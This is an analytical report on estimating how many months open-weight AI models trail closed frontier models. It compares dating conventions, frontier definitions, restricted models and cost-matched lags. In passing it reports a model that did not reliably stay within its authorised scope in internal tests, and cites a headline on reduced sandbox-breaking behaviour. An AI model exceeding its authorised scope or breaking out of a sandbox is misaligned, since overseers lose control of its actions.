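The announcement date is the best public evidence of when a capability became technically possible, although the developer must have had the model for some time before. The date of API access is more useful to a company choosing a supplier, because it shows when the company could first buy access to the model. The date the weights became downloadable matters most for misuse, because the developer loses control of the model that day.

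Defenders' time to prepare starts when they first get access to the closed model and ends when the weights of an equally capable model are released. First access may come during a limited preview, such as Mythos Preview. The period doesn't start at the announcement because, although it warns defenders, it doesn't give them a model to use.

API access also affects which models have scores. In its May 2026 table, Epoch AI labels four models as hosted without an API, and only one of them, Gemini 2.0 Pro, has an ECI score. A strong model available only as a chatbot may therefore be missing from the closed frontier line, which would make the lag look too short.

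### From o1 to DeepSeek-R1

OpenAI released its first reasoning model in stages. It offered o1-preview on 12 September 2024, launched the full o1 on 5 December and added an API version on 17 December. DeepSeek published R1's weights on 20 January 2025.

| Counting from | Days to R1 | R1's ECI score compared with that model's |
|---|---|---|
| o1-preview, 12 September | 130 | 3.9 points higher |
| o1's launch, 5 December | 46 | 3.0 points lower |
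| o1's API version, 17 December | 34 | 3.0 points lower |

The 130-day lag applies if R1 matched o1-preview, and the other two apply if it matched o1. The longest and shortest lags differ by 96 days. Switching the closed model from o1-preview to o1 accounts for 84 of those days, and counting from the release of o1's API version instead of o1's launch accounts for the other 12.

On the ECI, R1 matched o1-preview but not o1, so the lag consistent with this index is 130 days. DeepSeek's update of 28 May 2025 came within 0.6 points of o1. The first open model to score higher than o1 was Alibaba's Qwen3-235B-Thinking, whose weights came out on 25 July. Requiring a higher score therefore gives a lag of 7.6 months from o1's launch, or 7.2 months from the release of its API version. A claim that open developers matched o1 in 46 days relies on tests where R1 did better than it does on the ECI.

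Cloutier and colleagues' estimate of 8.5 months for the first reasoning era seems to combine two versions of o1. They count from o1-preview's release to R1's May update, but use the finished o1's score as the one to match. Counting from o1's own launch to the same update gives 5.7 months. Their estimate is a reasonable measure of how long after the first reasoning model appeared open developers caught up with its finished version, but it doesn't show how long they took to match any one model.

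### From o3 to Kimi K2.5

The choice of date matters much more for o3, because OpenAI announced it 117 days before releasing it. Its score in the May 2026 ECI table is 147.27. The table below shows three open models that could count as matching it, depending on how close the scores must be.

| Open model | Score compared with o3's | Weights published | Months from o3's release | Months from o3's announcement |
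|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 1.5 lower | 25 July 2025 | 3.3 | 7.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.8 lower | 1 December 2025 | 7.5 | 11.4 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 1.0 higher | 27 January 2026 | 9.4 | 13.2 |

Kimi K2.5 is the first open model in the table to score higher than o3. Counting from o3's announcement instead of first access adds 3.8 months to the lag in every row. The matching rule makes a larger difference, since allowing a shortfall of 1.5 points removes 6.1 months. Two analysts using the same index could therefore correctly calculate lags of 3.3 and 13.2 months behind o3.

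An earlier open model may have matched o3 without getting an ECI score. If MiniMax-M2, released on 27 October 2025, matched it, the lag from o3's release would be 6.4 months. M2 probably fell short, though, since its successor M2.5, released in February 2026, beats o3 by only 0.2 points. DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, a variant released on the same day as V3.2, is a stronger candidate because V3.2 was less than a point short of o3. If Speciale matched o3, the strict lag falls from 9.4 months to 7.5.

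Counting from the announcement also assumes that the o3 model OpenAI announced in December was as good as the version dated 16 April 2025. Epoch AI's table has a score for the April version but none for the December one. If OpenAI improved o3 before selling it, closed models reached a score of 147.27 after December, and the lag of 13.2 months is too long. If the announced version was stronger, perhaps because OpenAI gave it more computing time than customers could afford, Kimi K2.5 may not have matched it at all.

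The safest figure for o3 is therefore 9.4 months, because its starting date and score come from the same version of the model. The announcement date is still useful for judging how early OpenAI had shown that a model of roughly this kind was possible, but that requires using the December scores.

### The two date columns in Epoch AI's records

Epoch AI's tables have separate columns for the version release date and the publication date. Its guide to the model database groups a model's date with the title, authors and citations of the associated publication. The publication date therefore seems to be when the developer first presented a model, while the version release date is when a particular version became available.

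The columns do not always follow that distinction. Epoch AI gives Claude 3 Opus a release date of 29 February 2024, the date in the version's name, but a publication date of 4 March. Alibaba released QwQ-32B-Preview, an open reasoning model, on 28 November 2024, but its row has a publication date of 6 March 2025. That is a day after the release date of the later QwQ-32B, so the preview's row seems to use the later model's publication date.

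The October 2025 edition had a similar problem with model updates. Epoch AI gave R1's May 2025 update a publication date of 20 January 2025, the date of the original R1. Using that date would have credited open developers with the improved score 128 days before they reached it. The June 2025 version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, a closed Google model, had a publication date of 25 March, 72 days before its release. The first error shortens the estimated lag and the second lengthens it, but they would not reliably cancel out. By May 2026, Epoch AI had given both updates their own publication dates.

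The description of the May calculation refers to "release dates", which suggests that Epoch AI used the version release date. Repeating the strict calculation with each date column gives a rough check. For each day in the same period, January to May 2026, the calculation measures the time since the first closed model that scored above the best open one.

| Best open model | First closed model above it | Average lag using release dates (months) | Average lag using publication dates (months) |
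|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | o3 | 9.0 | 12.9 |
| Kimi K2.5 | GPT-5 | 7.0 | 7.1 |
| Kimi K2.6 | Gemini 3 Pro | 5.7 | 5.7 |
| Whole period | – | 7.0 | 8.0 |

The result with release dates is closer to the six months Epoch AI reports for its strict rule, but this only weakly supports the release date, because neither column reproduces that figure. The calculation may differ in some other way, or Epoch AI may have changed the table afterwards.

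An old date can also affect a new estimate. DeepSeek-V3.2 was the best open model with a score for only the first 26 days of 2026, yet moving o3's date back by 117 days adds 0.7 months to the average for the whole period. The other 0.3 months come from Kimi K2.5, whose publication date is six days after its release date. Using the publication date keeps DeepSeek-V3.2 as the best open model for those six days, and makes the lag on each of them about seven and a half months longer than it would be with Kimi K2.5.

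The problem should have shrunk during 2026. Once the best open model has passed o3, the choice of column no longer changes the starting date, because the two columns agree for GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and every closed model that later took the lead in the May table.

### When the weights come after the launch

Release dates for open models were rarely ambiguous while developers published the weights at launch. Epoch AI gives the same date in both date columns for R1, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi K2.6. But in the second half of 2026, several leading open models appeared publicly before anyone could download their weights.

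Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 in mid-August 2026. TechNode's *Z.ai launches GLM-5.3 with claimed 50% gain on coding benchmark* (17 August 2026) reported that the weights would follow two weeks later, once Z.ai had done more safety evaluation. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, the company worked with vetted security partners during those two weeks and published the model's scores on the cyber tests CyberGym and ExploitBench.

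People reacted to GLM-5.3 before its weights were out. On 17 August, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, linked to the launch page and warned that open-weight models with cyber skills near the frontier would probably increase the threat considerably. Z.ai was already claiming leading open-source results for the model. Estimates that rely on news reports or developers' claims will tend to date open models too early.

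If Z.ai kept to its schedule, it released the weights around the end of August. Barry's October estimate implies that GLM-5.3's score on the Cyber ECI matches where closed models stood between mid-March and mid-April. GLM-5.3 was therefore about 4.0 to 5.1 months behind at launch and 4.5 to 5.5 months behind when the weights were due. The October estimate does not depend on either date, because the model was available by then.

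Giving an updated model its predecessor's date can cause a larger error. TechNode reported that GLM-5.3 uses the same base model as GLM-5.2 and that Z.ai attributes the newer model's gains to further training. An analyst who treated GLM-5.3 as an update and kept GLM-5.2's date, as Epoch AI's October table did for R1, would date it to 16 June, two months before it became public.

Kimi K3 followed a similar course in July, when the British and American institutes tested it before Moonshot published the weights. Their early access gave both governments some warning, but the lag that matters for misuse lasted until the weights were public.

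Willison reported on Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October and the weights were released on 4 November, so the wait for them was at least 12 days. On version 4.3.2 of the Artificial Analysis index, the model was 31 days behind Claude Opus 5.5 on the first date and 43 days behind on the second. Those 12 days make up more than a quarter of the 43-day lag, though they would hardly matter to a lag of nine months.

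Companies known for open models don't always release a new model's weights. Alibaba released Qwen 3.6 Plus on 31 March 2026, and Epoch AI lists it as available only through an API. Its ECI score of 149.08 was higher than that of any open model at the time, so counting it as open on its launch day would have put it at the top of the open frontier line.

Users may not be able to get the announced performance even on the day the weights appear. Z.ai's page for the downloadable model, *GLM-5.3*, describes three levels of reasoning effort and advises users to keep the highest one to reproduce benchmark results. For its run of Humanity's Last Exam with tools, Z.ai let the model write up to 163,840 tokens and used a method for managing its context, the text it can take into account at once. To match that score, people who download the weights need enough hardware for such long runs and a similar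 set-up around the model. They can start building this when the weights are released, so the release date is an early estimate of when they can match the published score.

### What happens when the dates are mixed

Let a closed model be announced on day A and released on day R, and let an open model launch on day L and its weights appear on day W. There are four possible lags: W − A, W − R, L − A and L − R. If the closed model's announcement comes before its release and the open model's launch comes before its weights, W − A is the longest and L − R is the shortest. The difference between them is

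(W − A) − (L − R) = (R − A) + (W − L)

which is the sum of the two waits. To see how large this can be, take o3 and Kimi K2.5, and suppose that Moonshot had launched Kimi K2.5 two weeks before publishing its weights, as Z.ai planned for GLM-5.3.

| Open model's date | Counting from o3's announcement | Counting from o3's release |
|---|---|---|
| Weights published | 13.2 months | 9.4 months |
| Launch, two weeks earlier (invented) | 12.8 months | 8.9 months |

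Dating the closed model by its release and the open one by its announcement gives a lag of 8.9 months, the shortest of the four estimates. An analyst could easily do this by accident if they took closed models' dates from a benchmark table and open models' dates from the news. The opposite combination gives 13.2 months, which is 4.3 months longer.

The gap between announcement dates shows how long open developers took to present a similar result, provided that the scores belong to the models as announced. A customer who would use either model through an API should compare the dates of API access, even if the open model's weights come later. For misuse without safeguards, the relevant lag is W − R, the time from public access to the closed model to public access to the open model's weights.

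## Which closed model counts as the frontier

The estimated lag also depends on which closed models the analyst counts as the frontier, and in 2026 the strongest ones were not always for sale. In April, for example, Anthropic shared Claude Mythos Preview only with security partners, according to Quick Online Tips' *What Is Claude Mythos?* (2026). Analysts can define the frontier in at least five ways.

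| Frontier | Example from 2026 | Useful for |
|---|---|---|
| Best model on general sale | Claude Fable 5.2 | Customers choosing between open and closed models |
| Best model with restricted access | Claude Mythos Preview | Defenders who need to know how long their head start lasts |
| Best model known to exist | An internal Anthropic model | Judging how far ahead closed developers are in private |
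| Best model of one laboratory or country | Anthropic's best | Customers tied to one supplier, or governments comparing countries |
| Costliest mode of a model | GPT-5.5 Pro | Users for whom one good answer is worth a high price |

### The best model on sale

Raschka counts only closed models that the public can use, and notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private. Even among publicly available models, different models lead on different tests. In November 2026, Fable 5.2 led the coding test FrontierSWE v2 with 69.9% to GPT-6 Astra's 65.5%, while Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led a test of business tasks, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*.

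An open model can appear ahead or behind depending on which closed model it is compared with. The scores below come from Moonshot's own comparison, which the Chinese news site IT之家 reprinted in *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*.

| Test | Kimi K3.1 Pro (open) | Claude Fable 5.1 | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 65.7 | 57.9 | 58.2 | 66.4 |
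| Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 | 38.1 | 40.0 | 68.1 | 63.3 |
| HLE-Diamond | 39.4 | 55.1 | 65.8 | 60.9 |

On Terminal-Bench 4.0, the open model is 7.5 points ahead of Astra but 0.7 points behind Opus 5.5. On the science test, it trails Fable 5.1 by 1.9 points and Astra by 30.

An analyst can avoid naming a single leader by taking the best closed score on each test, but no single product achieves all those scores. On these three tests, Kimi K3.1 Pro trails the best closed scores by an average of 19.0 points and trails Astra, the best single closed model, by an average of 16.3.

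Choosing a frontier model by reputation can also distort the lag estimate. Cloutier and colleagues began their latest era with Claude Opus 4.5 because most experts considered it the first reliable agent, although GPT-5.2, released soon afterwards, did better on their tests. Starting from Opus 4.5 instead of GPT-5.2 shortens their estimated lag by 1.2 months.

### What a restricted model changes

Adding Mythos Preview to the closed frontier doesn't change GLM-5.2's backward-looking cyber lag of 4.3 months, because AISI and CAISI matched GLM-5.2 with Claude Opus 4.6, which had already come out in February.

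The vertical gap widens immediately. In ExploitBench, a model tries to turn 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into working exploits. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% in CAISI's tests.

| Closed model taken as the frontier | ExploitBench score (%) | Gap with GLM-5.2 (points) | Backward-looking cyber lag (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 (on sale) | 38.1 | 16.7 | 4.3 |
| GPT-5.5 (on sale) | 40.7 | 19.3 | 4.3 |
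| Claude Mythos Preview (restricted) | 57.2 | 35.8 | 4.3 |

GPT-5.5 scored highest in that assessment among the models on sale. Counting the restricted model as the frontier instead nearly doubles the gap. Limiting the comparison to Anthropic's models would more than double it.

ExploitBench is an extreme case. CAISI ran the same models on nine tests, and Mythos Preview scored higher than both GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 on five. It led the better of the two by 16.5 points on ExploitBench but by no more than 3.5 on the other four. On CTF-Archive, another cyber test, GPT-5.5 scored 70.5% and Mythos Preview 65.6%, so counting the restricted model would not widen the gap there.

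Counting a restricted model as the frontier can lengthen the backward-looking lag once open models have overtaken everything that was on sale before it. The lag then grows by the time it took for an equally good model to go on sale.

Amazon's open model Ergo, for example, was 175 days behind Claude Fable 5 by Raschka's count. Fable 5 went on sale on 9 June 2026, and Ergo's weights came out on 1 December. Anthropic's partners had received Mythos Preview in April, 40 to 69 days before Fable 5 went on sale, depending on the exact day. If Mythos Preview was already at least as good as Ergo, counting it as the frontier model would raise Ergo's lag from 5.7 months to between 7.1 and 8.0 months.

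### When the clock for Mythos starts

Mythos Preview also began a new forward-looking lag, since no open model had its abilities. That lag could be measured from the restricted preview in April or from the release of Fable 5, the first Mythos-class model on general sale. It could even be measured from when Anthropic finished training, which Cloutier and colleagues assume was in mid-February.

The date when an open model catches up with a closed one depends on the test. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that the open model Kimi K3 beat Fable 5 in front-end coding tests by the evaluator Arena. Moonshot planned to publish K3's weights on 27 July. On the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, however, Raschka puts K3 95 days behind at its release. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April, 95 days before 27 July, so K3 had not reached Fable 5's level on that index. Kimi K3.1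 Pro had passed that level by 4 November.

| Clock starts | Months to Kimi K3 | Months to Kimi K3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed end of training, mid-February | 5.3 | 8.6 |
| Restricted preview, April | 2.9–3.8 | 6.2–7.1 |
| General release of Fable 5, 9 June | 1.6 | 4.9 |

The February and April rows are based on the assumption that Mythos was already as good as Fable 5. If Anthropic improved it before June, the lags in those rows are too long. For a customer, it makes sense to measure the lag from 9 June, and 4.9 months is the better supported estimate because it comes from a broad index.

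For cyber skills, April is the better start date. Fable and Mythos have shared an underlying model since version 5, but Fable has filters that pass sensitive cyber and biology requests to a weaker Opus model. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) lists penetration testing and writing exploits among the requests that Fable 5.2 blocks. The general release in June therefore did not make Mythos-level cyber skills generally available. Selected defenders had been able to use them since April, but other defenders had to wait longer and so have less time to prepare.

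By early December, independent tests had not shown an open model matching Mythos Preview at cyber work. In July, UK AISI and CAISI found that Kimi K3 could not run code of its choice on the target in any of the 41 ExploitBench tasks. The most capable models managed this in 20 tasks on average. Shen (2026), in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, reports that K3 scored 32.2% overall, while top American models averaged 76.2%. Nobody can calculate a lag from this 44-point gap because the American models are unnamed, which leaves their release dates unknown.

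Later evidence is harder to interpret. Counting back by GLM-5.3's October lag gives a date around the time of Mythos Preview, but this does not show that GLM-5.3 had matched it. Moonshot reports a score of 74.7% on ExploitBench for Kimi K3.1 Pro, well above the 57.2% that CAISI measured for Mythos Preview. These scores come from separate runs by different testers, so they do not settle whether Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Mythos Preview. If it did not, the lag counted from April had reached 7.1 to 8.1 months by 3 December.

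### Models that developers keep back

Epoch AI warns that it may underestimate the lag because closed laboratories sometimes keep their most capable models private for safety, commercial or competitive reasons. Its May 2026 table lists AI Co-Mathematician, an unreleased Google DeepMind system, without a score.

Developers restricted or withheld several strong models in the autumn of 2026:

- OpenAI began rolling out GPT-6 Astra in September but limited its full cyber functions to a small group of testers, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (September 2026). Astra therefore belongs to the general-sale frontier for most work and to the restricted frontier for cyber.
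- Google restricted initial access to Gemini 4 Argon, according to Business Today's *Gemini 4 Argon is built for longer work tasks* (October 2026). Artificial Analysis had nevertheless scored it by 23 October, when Willison quoted the result.
- OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. The model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026).

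Analysts have good reason to leave out models like GPT-6.1 Astra, which customers cannot use. It may be better than GPT-6 Astra, but analysts cannot place it on the frontier line without an independent score. If private results counted, a developer could also lengthen the measured lag by announcing a high score that nobody could check.

This argument is weaker for restricted models, because outsiders can sometimes test them. CAISI scored Mythos Preview although it was not on general sale. An unreleased model may also have users inside the company that developed it. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger Zvi describes a METR report estimating that AI had made research and development inside Anthropic about 1.9 times as fast. The estimate was for an internal system called Model 4, while Mythos 5.2 is a variant of Model 3. Model 4 is therefore a candidate for the best model known to exist, but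 a research speed-up is not a benchmark score, so it can't be used to calculate a lag.

Counting private models fairly also requires treating both sides alike. Suppose the usual lag, from the closed model's release to the open weights, is L. Let h_C be the time the closed developer had its finished model before releasing it, and h_O the time the open developer had its own before publishing the weights. The lag between the developers is then

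D = L + h_C − h_O

Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights 148 days after Anthropic released Fable 5. If Anthropic finished training that model 114 days before releasing it, as Cloutier and colleagues assume, L + h_C is 262 days. But Moonshot began selling access to K3.1 Pro at least 12 days before it published the weights, so h_O is at least 12 days. D is therefore at most 250 days, or 8.2 months, and would be shorter if Moonshot tested the finished model privately before selling access.

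OpenAI also waited 218 days between finishing training GPT-4 and releasing it, according to Cloutier and colleagues. If their date for Mythos is right, the wait was 104 days shorter in 2026, so lags based on release dates would understate how much open developers have caught up since 2023. But two models are too few to establish a trend.

Open developers hold back abilities too. Moonshot removed cybersecurity data from K3.1 Pro's training, according to Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro*. The published model solved 81% of the problems on Moonshot's exploit test, compared with 90.5% for a version without this restriction. The stronger version matters when comparing what Moonshot and Anthropic can build, but it should not count towards the lag for misuse because nobody outside Moonshot can download it.

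### Pro and Deep Think modes

OpenAI's Pro modes and Google's Deep Think modes use more compute per answer than the ordinary versions. Unlike Mythos Preview, they are available to any paying customer, so leaving them out understates what customers can buy from closed developers. People who run an open model can also use more compute, for example by generating many answers and choosing the best, but benchmark tables seldom include a score for this. A Pro mode may therefore be ahead partly because its developer spent more on the run. Comparing models at equal cost would address this.

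In Epoch AI's May 2026 table, Pro modes score higher on the ECI than the ordinary models by 0.5 points for GPT-5.2, 1.6 for GPT-5.4 and 1.1 for GPT-5.5. Recalculated from that table, the average vertical gap for January to late May is 8.2 points with Pro modes and 7.5 without. At 14 to 15 points a year, that 0.7-point difference equals a little over half a month.

Under the strict matching rule, Pro modes do not change the lag in this period, because none of the closed models that determine it (o3, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro) is a costly mode of another model.

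Under Epoch AI's 5% rule, a half-point difference can substantially change the estimated lag. Leaving out Pro modes cuts Kimi K2.6's release-day lag from 4.3 months to 2.4 if it matches ordinary GPT-5.2 under the rule but not the Pro version released the same day as GPT-5.2.

Missing results also complicate the choice. The same table has no score for o1-pro, so a frontier based on it can include costly modes for only some generations of models.

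### A frontier of one laboratory or country

Haselhorst has charted how many months each record-setting OpenAI model led or trailed Anthropic on the ECI. According to Epoch AI's scores and release dates, Anthropic took 6.0 months to beat GPT-5, with Claude Opus 4.6. The earlier Opus 4.5 had fallen short by only 0.11 points, and treating that as a tie would cut GPT-5's lead to 3.6 months. GPT-5.2 Pro's lead lasted 1.8 months.

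Choosing one laboratory over the other greatly changes the estimated lag of open models. The table uses the same scores and release dates, and requires the closed model to score higher than the open one.

| Open model and release date | Months behind all closed models | Months behind OpenAI | Months behind Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2, 1 December 2025 | 7.5 | 7.5 | 2.1 |
| Kimi K2.5, 27 January 2026 | 5.7 | 5.7 | 2.1 |
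| Kimi K2.6, 20 April 2026 | 5.0 | 4.3 | 2.4 |

The estimated lag behind OpenAI's models alone fell by more than 40% in under five months, while the estimated lag behind Anthropic's alone hardly changed. The backward-looking lag behind a single laboratory can never be longer than the lag behind all closed models together, because closed models as a group reach every score at least as early as any one laboratory does.

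Anthropic's short lead on the ECI probably reflects the index's emphasis on mathematics and reasoning as well as the quality of the models. Cloutier and colleagues say that Anthropic did not compete for the top of the reasoning leaderboards in 2024 and 2025, when it was turning Claude into a coding agent. A company that buys only from Anthropic could still use the last column, but a lag measured on the kind of work it does would be more useful.

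Limiting the comparison by country can matter as much. On 3 December 2026, Raschka put Amazon Ergo, the leading American open model, 177 days behind the closed frontier, compared with 93 for Kimi K3.1 Pro. An organisation that cannot use Chinese models therefore faces a lag of almost six months instead of three. If only Chinese closed models counted, the lag could disappear, since Kimi K2.6 scored higher on the ECI at release than Alibaba's API-only Qwen 3.6 Plus.

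## Lags when the models must cost about the same to run

Most of the lags so far compare the best scores that open and closed models have reached, regardless of what the models cost to run. A cost-matched lag compares the best scores each side can reach on the same budget, which can reverse the result. In June 2026, GLM-5.2 was 3.4 months behind the closed frontier on the Artificial Analysis index, but no closed model could match its score at the same cost.

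### A separate lag for each budget

Draw the two frontier lines again, this time counting only results that cost at most b per task. Let T(t, b) be the first date on which this closed line reached the open line's current score. The cost-matched lag is then

B(t, b) = t − T(t, b)

With an unlimited budget, this is the ordinary backward-looking lag. If no closed model has reached the open model's score within the budget, open models lead at that budget.

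The models below are invented, and separate from those in the earlier examples.

| Month of release | Model | Score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Closed A | 70 | $2.00 |
| 7 | Closed B | 50 | $0.10 |
| 8 | Closed C | 67 | $0.50 |
| 10 | Open D, high effort | 65 | $0.40 |
| 10 | Open D, low effort | 57 | $0.08 |

In month 10, the lag depends on the budget.

| Budget per task | Best closed score | Best open score | Lag |
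|---|---|---|---|
| $2.00 | 70 | 65 | 6 months |
| $0.50 | 67 | 65 | 2 months |
| $0.10 | 50 | 57 | none (open leads by 7 points) |

A small change in the budget can greatly change the estimated lag. At a budget of $0.45, Closed C is too expensive, and the two-month lag becomes a 15-point lead for the open model. An analyst should therefore report the lag at several budgets.

Each effort setting needs its own row, as with Open D, because the highest setting sometimes adds cost without raising the score. *Science Prediction Universe* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents, ran GPT-6 Astra at medium and maximum effort. Maximum effort cost a median of 5.3 times as much on the same task and scored no higher. A tester who recorded only the maximum setting would make Astra look too expensive for many budgets, and might wrongly conclude that open models are ahead at those budgets.

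### Why the price of a token misleads

Providers charge by the token, with separate prices for input, for cached input (text the model has read before) and for output. One attempt at a task costs

n_in × p_in + n_cached × p_cached + n_out × p_out

where each n is a number of tokens and each p a price. A reasoning model's thinking counts as output, usually the most expensive kind, so a talkative model can cost more than its prices suggest. *Switchcraft* (2026), a study of software that picks a model for each request, compared the open Qwen-3.5-9B with the closed GPT-5-nano. Qwen had the same input price and a lower output price, but it cost 29% more per query.

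GLM-5.2 used 43,000 output tokens per task on the Artificial Analysis index in June 2026, including 37,000 for reasoning. The design firm ZURB reports that a closed Grok model used about 14,000. At those counts, a closed developer could charge up to about $13.50 per million output tokens, three times GLM-5.2's price of $4.40, and its output would cost no more per task.

Token counts are also a poor measure of running cost unless prices are included. *Democratizing Robot-Use Agents* (2026) reports that Astra's input price doubles and its output price rises by half on requests with more than 272,000 input tokens. In *Science Prediction Universe*, the cheapest agent read 2.6 times as many prompt tokens as Astra at medium effort, for about 2% of the cost.

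Failed attempts cost money too. If a model solves a task with probability p on each independent try, and the user can recognise a wrong answer, the expected cost per solved task is the cost per attempt divided by p. A model that costs $0.10 per attempt and succeeds 20% of the time costs $0.50 per solved task. One that costs $0.30 per attempt and succeeds 75% of the time is cheaper, at $0.40 per solved task. Retrying doesn't help on tasks that a model can never solve, so the cost per solved task means little without the share of tasks solved.

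### AISI's prices

AISI compared costs for the pairs of models it had judged about equal on short cyber tasks, using the developers' own list prices.

| What the money buys | Closed model | Open model | Closed price ÷ open price |
|---|---|---|---|
| A run of 100 million tokens | Opus 4.6, about $85 | GLM-5.2, $46 | 1.8 |
| A run of 100 million tokens | Opus 4.5, about $85 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, $1.19 | 71 |
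| One reliably solved task | Opus 4.6, $15.17 | GLM-5.2, $6.12 | 2.5 |
| One reliably solved task | Opus 4.5, $12.50 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, $0.28 | 45 |

A few months after each closed model came out, an open model could do some of the same work for much less money. The rows for solved tasks are the better guide because a run of 100 million tokens costs the same no matter how little the model achieves.

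These results do not yet give a cost-matched lag, because AISI compared prices at roughly equal ability rather than abilities at equal budgets. The prices per solved task also cover only tasks that both models solved every time, which leaves out the harder tasks and the cost of failures. AISI did not price any small closed models, which might have done the same tasks for less than Opus.

AISI's tests on a simulated network could provide part of the missing equal-cost comparison. If cost rises in proportion to tokens, the $46 that pays for a full GLM-5.2 run would buy 54 million tokens from Opus 4.6. AISI plotted each model's progress against the tokens it had used, so a tester could compare GLM-5.2's full run with Opus 4.6's progress at 54 million tokens. The $1.19 that pays for V4 Pro's run would buy only 1.4 million tokens from Opus 4.5.

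### List price, hosting and owned hardware

An open model has several prices. When CAISI compared costs at the start of May 2026, DeepSeek's list prices for V4 Pro were $1.74 per million input tokens and $3.48 per million output tokens. On 22 May, DeepSeek made prices of $0.435 and $0.87 permanent, according to Codersera's *Kimi K2.6 vs DeepSeek V4 vs GLM-5.1* (2026). The price of cached input, $0.003625, was also a quarter of CAISI's figure.

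AISI's $1.19 must reflect the lower price, because at CAISI's price 100 million tokens would have cost $1.45 even if all of them were cached input. That many cached tokens would cost $0.36 at the lower price and $26 with GLM-5.2. Since long runs involve so much rereading, the price of cached input probably explains much of the cost difference between the two open models.

The price cut also changes CAISI's result. CAISI compared the cost of running V4 Pro and GPT-5.4 mini, a small closed model of similar ability, on questions that both answered correctly. V4 Pro was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, and its cost ranged from 53% below GPT-5.4 mini's to 41% above it. At a quarter of the price, V4 Pro would have been 65% to 88% cheaper on all seven.

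Companies other than the developer can host an open model and set their own prices. AISI did not run the open models through their developers, so it warns that real costs may differ from its estimates. *DuoCook* (2026), a benchmark based on a cooking game, ran the open model qwen3.8-27b through OpenRouter, which passes requests to different hosts. The bill was higher than the list price implied because OpenRouter sometimes sent requests to more expensive hosts.

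Users can also buy the hardware. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeekv4 Pro 0813 1.6T · Performance per Dollar* puts the full cost of owning one NVIDIA B200 chip at $1.73 an hour for a very large cloud company. Eight chips cost $13.84 an hour, whether or not they are in use, and would have to complete about 12 of AISI's long runs every hour to match DeepSeek's list price. Owning hardware therefore suits users with heavy, steady workloads. It also suits users who can't send their data to anyone else.

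Customers of a closed model must pay the price its developer or the developer's partners charge, including any profit. List prices are therefore the right ones to use when estimating a customer's cost-matched lag, but they are a poor measure of technical efficiency because part of the price difference between models may be profit margin.

### Reading the lag from score and cost charts

Artificial Analysis' *GLM-5.2 is the new leading open weights model* (2026) gives scores and costs per task on version 4.1 of its index. GLM-5.2 scored 51 at about $0.46 per task. DeepSeek V4 Pro and MiniMax-M3 both scored 44, at $0.05 and $0.18. GLM-5.2 was on the Pareto frontier, meaning that no other model scored at least as high for the same cost or less, so open models had no lag at a budget of $0.46 per task.

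That lead was short. ZURB reports that by July the closed GPT-5.6 Luna had also scored 51, at about $0.21. The best open score at that budget on the June list was 44, so closed models were now ahead. Then an open model, DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731, scored 50 at roughly $0.028 in a chart that Willison described, and similar models cost ten times as much.

| Period in 2026 | Budget per task | Best open score | Best closed score |
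|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-June | $0.46 | 51 | below 51 |
| July | $0.21 | 44 | at least 51 |
| After V4 Flash 0731 | $0.03 | 50 | below 50 |

These comparisons show who leads, but measuring a closed model's lead in months requires the date when a closed model first matched the open model's score within the budget. Finding that date requires the scores and past prices of small closed models, which analysts of frontier models often leave out. Version 5 of the index also uses different tests, so its scores can't be added to the table.

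The reasoning models of early 2025 show a similar crossover on ARC-AGI-2. The scores below come from a table by ARC Prize.

| Budget per task | Best closed model in the table | Best open model in the table |
|---|---|---|
| $0.02 | Grok 3 Mini (low), 0.4% | Llama 4 Maverick, 0.0% |
| $0.10 | Grok 3 Mini (low), 0.4% | DeepSeek R1, 1.3% |
| $0.50 | Claude Sonnet 4, 5.9% | DeepSeek R1, 1.3% |
| $2.00 | Claude Opus 4, 8.6% | DeepSeek R1, 1.3% |

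R1 leads at $0.10, but with scores this low its lead could easily be luck. The table also covers only general models. Later that year, the winner of a competition for purpose-built systems scored 24% at $0.20 per task, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). The winners worked under strict computing limits and published their solutions, but the score of a system built for one kind of puzzle is weak evidence about the lag between general models.

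An inexpensive open-weight model can still trail a closed model at a similar cost. On a benchmark run by the data company Surge AI, V4 Pro reached 83% of the top score for about $34, less than a tenth of what the top-scoring model cost. GPT-5.5 offered a slightly better combination of score and cost. It came out only one day before V4 Pro, so if no older closed model did as well for the money, open-weight and closed models were practically level at that budget.

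### How fast a fixed score becomes cheaper

Cost-matched comparisons change quickly because the price of any given score is falling. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, combined token counts from Epoch AI's tests with archived prices from April 2024 to November 2025. They fitted

log(price) = β₀ + β₁ × logit(score) + β₂ × t

where price is the cost of running the whole benchmark, t is time in years and logit(score) is the logarithm of the odds of a right answer. The price of a fixed score then falls by a factor of e^(−β₂) each year. The table gives that factor for models that improved on earlier ones in score or price.

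| Benchmark | All models | 90% interval | Open models only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 5.3 | 2.4–11.5 | 4.6 |
| OTIS Mock AIME | 11.7 | 5.3–25.9 | 4.7 |
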